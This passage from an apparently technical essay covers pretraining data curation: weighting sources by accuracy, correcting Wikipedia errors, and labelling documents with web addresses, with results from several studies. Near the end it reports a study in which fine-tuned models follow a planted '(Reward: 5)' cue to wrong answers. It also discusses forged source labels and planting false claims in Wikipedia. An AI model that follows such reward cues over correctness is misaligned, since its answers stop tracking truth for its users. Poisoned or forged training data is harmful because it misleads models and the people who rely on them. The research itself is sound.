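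Some facts may exist only in text that such filters reject. Varshney and colleagues found that keeping only documents free of local or cultural context improved reasoning and coding but slightly worsened results on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that includes law and regional history. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual errors mainly to the uneven distribution of facts in training text rather than to noisy data. If that is right, removing the few pages about an obscure subject could do more harm than the errors they contain.

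The rule for combining sources also implies that weak sources are worth keeping. With two possible answers, a source's weight, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), is positive if the source is right more than half the time, so a weak source should still get some weight, though less than a strong one. Suppose a local history forum is the only place that records when a mill closed, and such forums are right 80% of the time. Without the forum, the model could only guess the year.

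### Setting weights by topic

Weighting each topic separately would avoid some of these problems. The developers of the Beam model separated pages about science, code and mathematics before applying any general filters, so that rules for ordinary prose wouldn't remove equations. Varshney and colleagues suggest using different filters at different stages of training, since strict filters favor reasoning and broad ones preserve factual knowledge.

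Accuracy could determine the weights in the same way. The 2014 comparison with textbooks found Wikipedia's drug information 99.7% accurate, which would give it a weight of 5.81, about four times that of a page that is 80% accurate. Rector's nine-article sample suggested that Wikipedia's history articles are only 80% accurate. That sample is far too small to use for setting weights, but the calculation shows how large a difference between topics a single weight for all of Wikipedia might miss.

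Better estimates are feasible. If 1% of statements are false in one topic and 3% in another, checking about 760 facts from each would detect the difference four times out of five. Chen and colleagues divided their web text into 24 topics, so covering them all would take about 18,000 facts. Checking the same number from ordinary web pages would provide the comparison that the Wikipedia studies lack. This is a lot of work for human checkers but a small expense compared with a large training run.

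Weighting individual passages would be even more precise, because most errors are in otherwise accurate articles. But it requires a way to recognize the inaccurate passages. The age of a revision is a weak indicator of accuracy, and models that rate documents have trouble detecting plausible mistakes.

### Correcting the text first

If a curator can identify a false statement, correcting it is better than reducing its weight. In the reversed example, Wikipedia and three other passages have the wrong answer and six have the right one. The probability of the right answer then depends on what the curator does with Wikipedia's statement:

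| Treatment of Wikipedia's statement | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 60% | 50% |
| Delete it | 67% | 67% |
| Correct it | 70% | 75% |

Correction is the only one of these that makes extra passes helpful, so it makes sense to correct a source before repeating it.

This is difficult to do at scale. CLAIRE, a program by Semnani and colleagues, flagged 44 facts in a random sample. Deleting them all would have removed 21 with no confirmed contradiction, and probably some true facts among the other 23.

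Human review avoids these mistakes but takes a long time. If Wikipedia's prose contains about 0.8 billion facts and the program flags 6.3% of them, as it did in that sample, reviewers would have about 50 million flags to check. At one minute each, this would take around 420 years of full-time work. Newer language models should raise fewer false alarms and could do much of the checking. A curator could also start with the articles the developer plans to repeat most, and with numbers and dates, where contradictions are most common.

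Developers already use language models to rewrite web pages for training, but mainly to improve the writing. If a rewrite keeps a false claim, it may make a model more likely to repeat that claim, because models tend to favor formal prose when sources conflict. To make the text more accurate, the rewriting program would have to check each claim against sources that didn't copy it from the page or from Wikipedia, and keep the original wording when it can't find such a source.

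## Labelling text with its source

A curator has to judge the accuracy of text before correcting or reweighting it. Labelling text with its source, such as a web address, does not require this judgment, because the model can learn during pretraining how the sources differ.

Without labels, a model learns a single blend of all its sources:

P(text) = Σ P(source) × P(text | source)

If passages are labelled with their source, a model can learn P(text | source) separately for each source. In the earlier example, Wikipedia and three of the nine other passages have the right answer, so without labels, a model that matches frequencies gives that answer a probability of 40%. With labels, it can give the right answer a probability of 100% after Wikipedia's address and 33% after the others.

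But people rarely type a web address before a question. Without one, the model has to average over the sources again:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 33% = 40%

Labels therefore improve ordinary answers only if the model learns to favor the better source when no label is present, or if the developer's software adds a label to each question.

### Web addresses before documents

Gao, Wettig and colleagues' 2025 method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), has three steps:

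1. Take the site name from each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org.
2. For the first 90% of training, put the site name before the document, and compute the loss only on the document's own tokens.
3. For the last 10%, train on documents without site names.

The last step matters. Gao and colleagues tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model on ten question sets without giving it any addresses. The model averaged 50.3 when its training had included addresses throughout, 55.7 when it had never included them, and 56.7 with MeCo. MeCo reached 56.7 with 160 billion training tokens, while standard training needed 240 billion.

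| Parameters and corpus | Average: standard | Average: MeCo | TruthfulQA: standard | TruthfulQA: MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

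The average score rose in all six comparisons, though each is based on a single run. (The largest model trained on 80 billion tokens and the others on 160 billion.) Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose in three comparisons and fell in three, and only the gain on C4 is clearly larger than chance would produce.

A higher TruthfulQA score can also mean that a model has learned less. The standard 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1 after a tenth of its training on DCLM and 35.2 at the end. The model that always had addresses in training was the worst overall but scored 41.0. So these scores are poor evidence that labels make a model more truthful.

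#### Choosing an address

Gao and colleagues also put a web address before the test questions. With a made-up address suited to each test, such as factquizmaster.com, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's barely changed. The choice of address made more difference when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Using Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely.

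On TruthfulQA, the invented web address factcheckfun.com raised the standard model's score by 1.9 points and the MeCo model's by 1.6, so training with labels gave no extra benefit there. An invented site has no record of accuracy, so its name must have raised scores by suggesting a kind of text, such as quiz answers.

#### Scrambled addresses

When Gao and colleagues replaced every site name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7. Short topic descriptions written by a language model gave almost the same score, 56.6, but the ending of the web address alone (such as "org") gave only 56.2. The label seems to help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

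A model could still learn that documents labelled with one random string are unusually reliable, as models did with the random tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment. Gao and colleagues suggest that their model may favor useful sources in this way, or may organize its knowledge better without learning anything about quality. Their tests can't distinguish between these explanations or establish that the model judges truth.

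### Useful text among junk

MeCo builds on an experiment with invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model stores per parameter. With 100 exposures to each fact and no other text, their best models stored at least one bit per parameter. They then filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

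Junk data reduced how many useful facts the model could store by a factor of up to 20. Putting the same special token before every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two, and with 300 exposures it removed the loss entirely. Each biography holds about 48 bits besides the name, so at one bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store about 2.1 million biographies. With junk and no token, that falls to about 105,000. Adding the token raises it to about a million.

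Allen-Zhu and Li propose putting "wikipedia.org" before Wikipedia's text for the same reason, and argue that models can find the knowledge-rich sites without help. But the junk in their experiment wasn't false and never contradicted the useful biographies. It did harm because it was too varied to learn, and junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm. A site that repeats one myth consistently is easy to learn from, so a marker could also help a model remember the myth.

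### When labels help

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) later found smaller and less consistent benefits in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Labelling text with its full web address raised the average on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9 when it included none. Gao and colleagues' main results also come from prompts with five examples. Labels for broad topics or educational quality didn't help, and adding a quality label to the address canceled the gain. The researchers couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data and testing software.

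A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that more detailed labels worked better. A two-digit quality score raised the average to 47.3, while the same score rounded to a whole number did not help. The full address helped more than either the site name or the rest of the address alone. However, adding the same five meaningless tokens to every document raised the average to 47.1, so some of the gain may not come from the information in the labels.

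Prompt length seems to matter because a model that gets the source from a label has less practice in working it out. Its prediction without a label is

P(next | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(next | prompt, source)

Labels make the last factor easier to learn, but they may make the model worse at the one before it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Five either-or choices determined the grammar of each text, and labels on half the training texts revealed some or all of those choices. The table shows how often the trained models completed an unlabeled text grammatically.

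| Tokens in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels revealing three choices | Labels revealing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

A short factual question resembles the first row more than the last, though it usually contains more clues than five symbols of an artificial language. Higuchi and colleagues also found no significant difference in calibration when the test text had no labels. That is discouraging, but they averaged over all the text, so they could have missed a change confined to some kinds of text.

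Labels are more clearly useful when the right answer depends on them. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with and without a web address, country and continent. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes the census, and changed the country in the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted toward the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, and the one trained without labels did so in 21.4%. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Model size therefore mattered much more than labeled training, but the design is good for testing labels because the text is the same in both cases.

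### Training a model to cite its sources

A label before a document helps a model predict the text from the source, but to cite a source, the model has to predict the source from the text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the people's last names. After further pretraining the model on all the documents, the researchers trained it to answer questions with citations for half of the documents and tested it on the other half.

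The model cited documents poorly when a document's identifier appeared only at its start or only at its end. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80%. Another method avoided this repetition by putting one identifier at the end and training the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it.

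*DebugLM*, a 2026 system, takes a coarser approach. Developers can switch on a mode in which the model outputs the name of the training dataset behind a response.

Citations like these could help a curator trace a wrong answer to a faulty Wikipedia sentence and correct that sentence before the next training run. They wouldn't show that an answer is true, since a model can accurately cite a page that is wrong. Each fact in Khalifa and colleagues' test came from one document, so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources.

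### What a label would need to include

The label en.wikipedia.org is the same for a carefully reviewed drug article and a neglected stub. At best, a model could learn Wikipedia's average reliability from it. Learn2Discern, a benchmark built from real news sites, has a similar limitation, according to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026): credibility varies from claim to claim, so a rating for a whole site can be misleading. A label meant to improve truthfulness would need more fields:

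| Field | What a model could learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site and language edition | How one edition differs from another | Averages over every topic |
| Topic | Where the source is strong or weak | Narrow topics have little evidence |
| Revision date | Which of two figures is newer | A new revision may contain old errors |
| Dispute tags | Which statements editors doubt | Editors leave most errors untagged |
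| Reference status | Which statements have a citation | The cited source may not support the statement |

The date is probably the most promising field, because an old population figure and a new one can both be right for their time. Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest dates as a next step. Tags and references apply to particular sentences, so a label for the whole article would lose much of their value. More frequent labels add more tokens. Wikipedia's articles average about 530 tokens, so one 20-token label per article adds about 4%, while one before every 100 tokens adds 20%.

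Even a detailed label can't reveal an error that nothing else in the corpus contradicts. A model can learn that passages marked "disputed" are less reliable only from cases where other text covers the same facts. It might then be less confident about other disputed passages too, which is the effect to test for.

### A test of richer labels

A direct test would train four versions of a model on the same documents in the same order:

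1. No labels.
2. Site names only.
3. Full labels with all five fields.
4. Full labels shuffled among the documents, so that they have the same form but no useful information.

The last version is needed because even meaningless tokens improved scores in *Beyond URLs*. All four versions would finish training on the same unlabeled text, as in MeCo. Gao and colleagues' main model took 1,536 H100 GPU-hours to train, so three runs of each version would take about 18,400.

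The test questions should come from many topics, with answers checked against sources that didn't copy from Wikipedia. For each topic, the researchers would compute

gap = |average confidence − share of answers that are right|

In the earlier example of a model that was 96% confident in every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points on the better topics and 8 on the worse ones, although the overall gap is zero. With 1,000 questions per topic, the margin of error at 88% accuracy would be about 2 points, small enough to detect whether labels had halved the larger gap. Accuracy should be reported alongside the gap, since a model that is usually wrong but has correspondingly low confidence would also have a small gap.

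The most important comparison is on questions without labels, because people don't label their questions. If full labels narrow the gaps on those questions and shuffled labels don't, the information in the labels has improved calibration. If the gaps narrow only when the question is labelled too, developers would need software to choose a label for each question. Further runs should drop one field at a time, since combined labels have sometimes worked worse than a single label.

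### Forged labels, ignored labels and slant

The test should also include questions with misleading labels. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without the note, the models still got 72% to 78% right on average, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference.

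A nonsense word worked as well as "Reward", but the effect depended on how reliable the note was in training. On another set of questions, one model followed a misplaced note 94.6% of the time if the note had always been right in training, and 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time. A note that marks an answer is a much stronger cue than a web address before a document. Even so, if a label is nearly always reliable in training, anyone who can forge it could use it to mislead the model effectively.

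Developers could make labels harder to forge by enclosing real ones in special tokens, as Fan and colleagues did, and removing those tokens from web pages and users' prompts. Someone could still plant a false claim in Wikipedia, where it would get a genuine label.

A model can also interpret a label correctly but ignore it, as Ahdritz and Kleiman found with documents labeled as fan fiction. Learn2Discern separately scores how a model judges a source and whether it acts on that judgment, and the proposed experiment should do the same.

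When a label works, the model imitates everything typical of the source. A model prompted with Wikipedia's address may reproduce its political lean along with its accurate dates. If prompted with the Croatian edition's address, it could repeat that edition's old account of Jasenovac. Adding revision dates would help the model distinguish articles written while the edition was captured from later ones, but only if other text contradicted the captured articles often enough for the model to learn the difference.

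Labels also cannot fill gaps in coverage. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of training, the model became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels.
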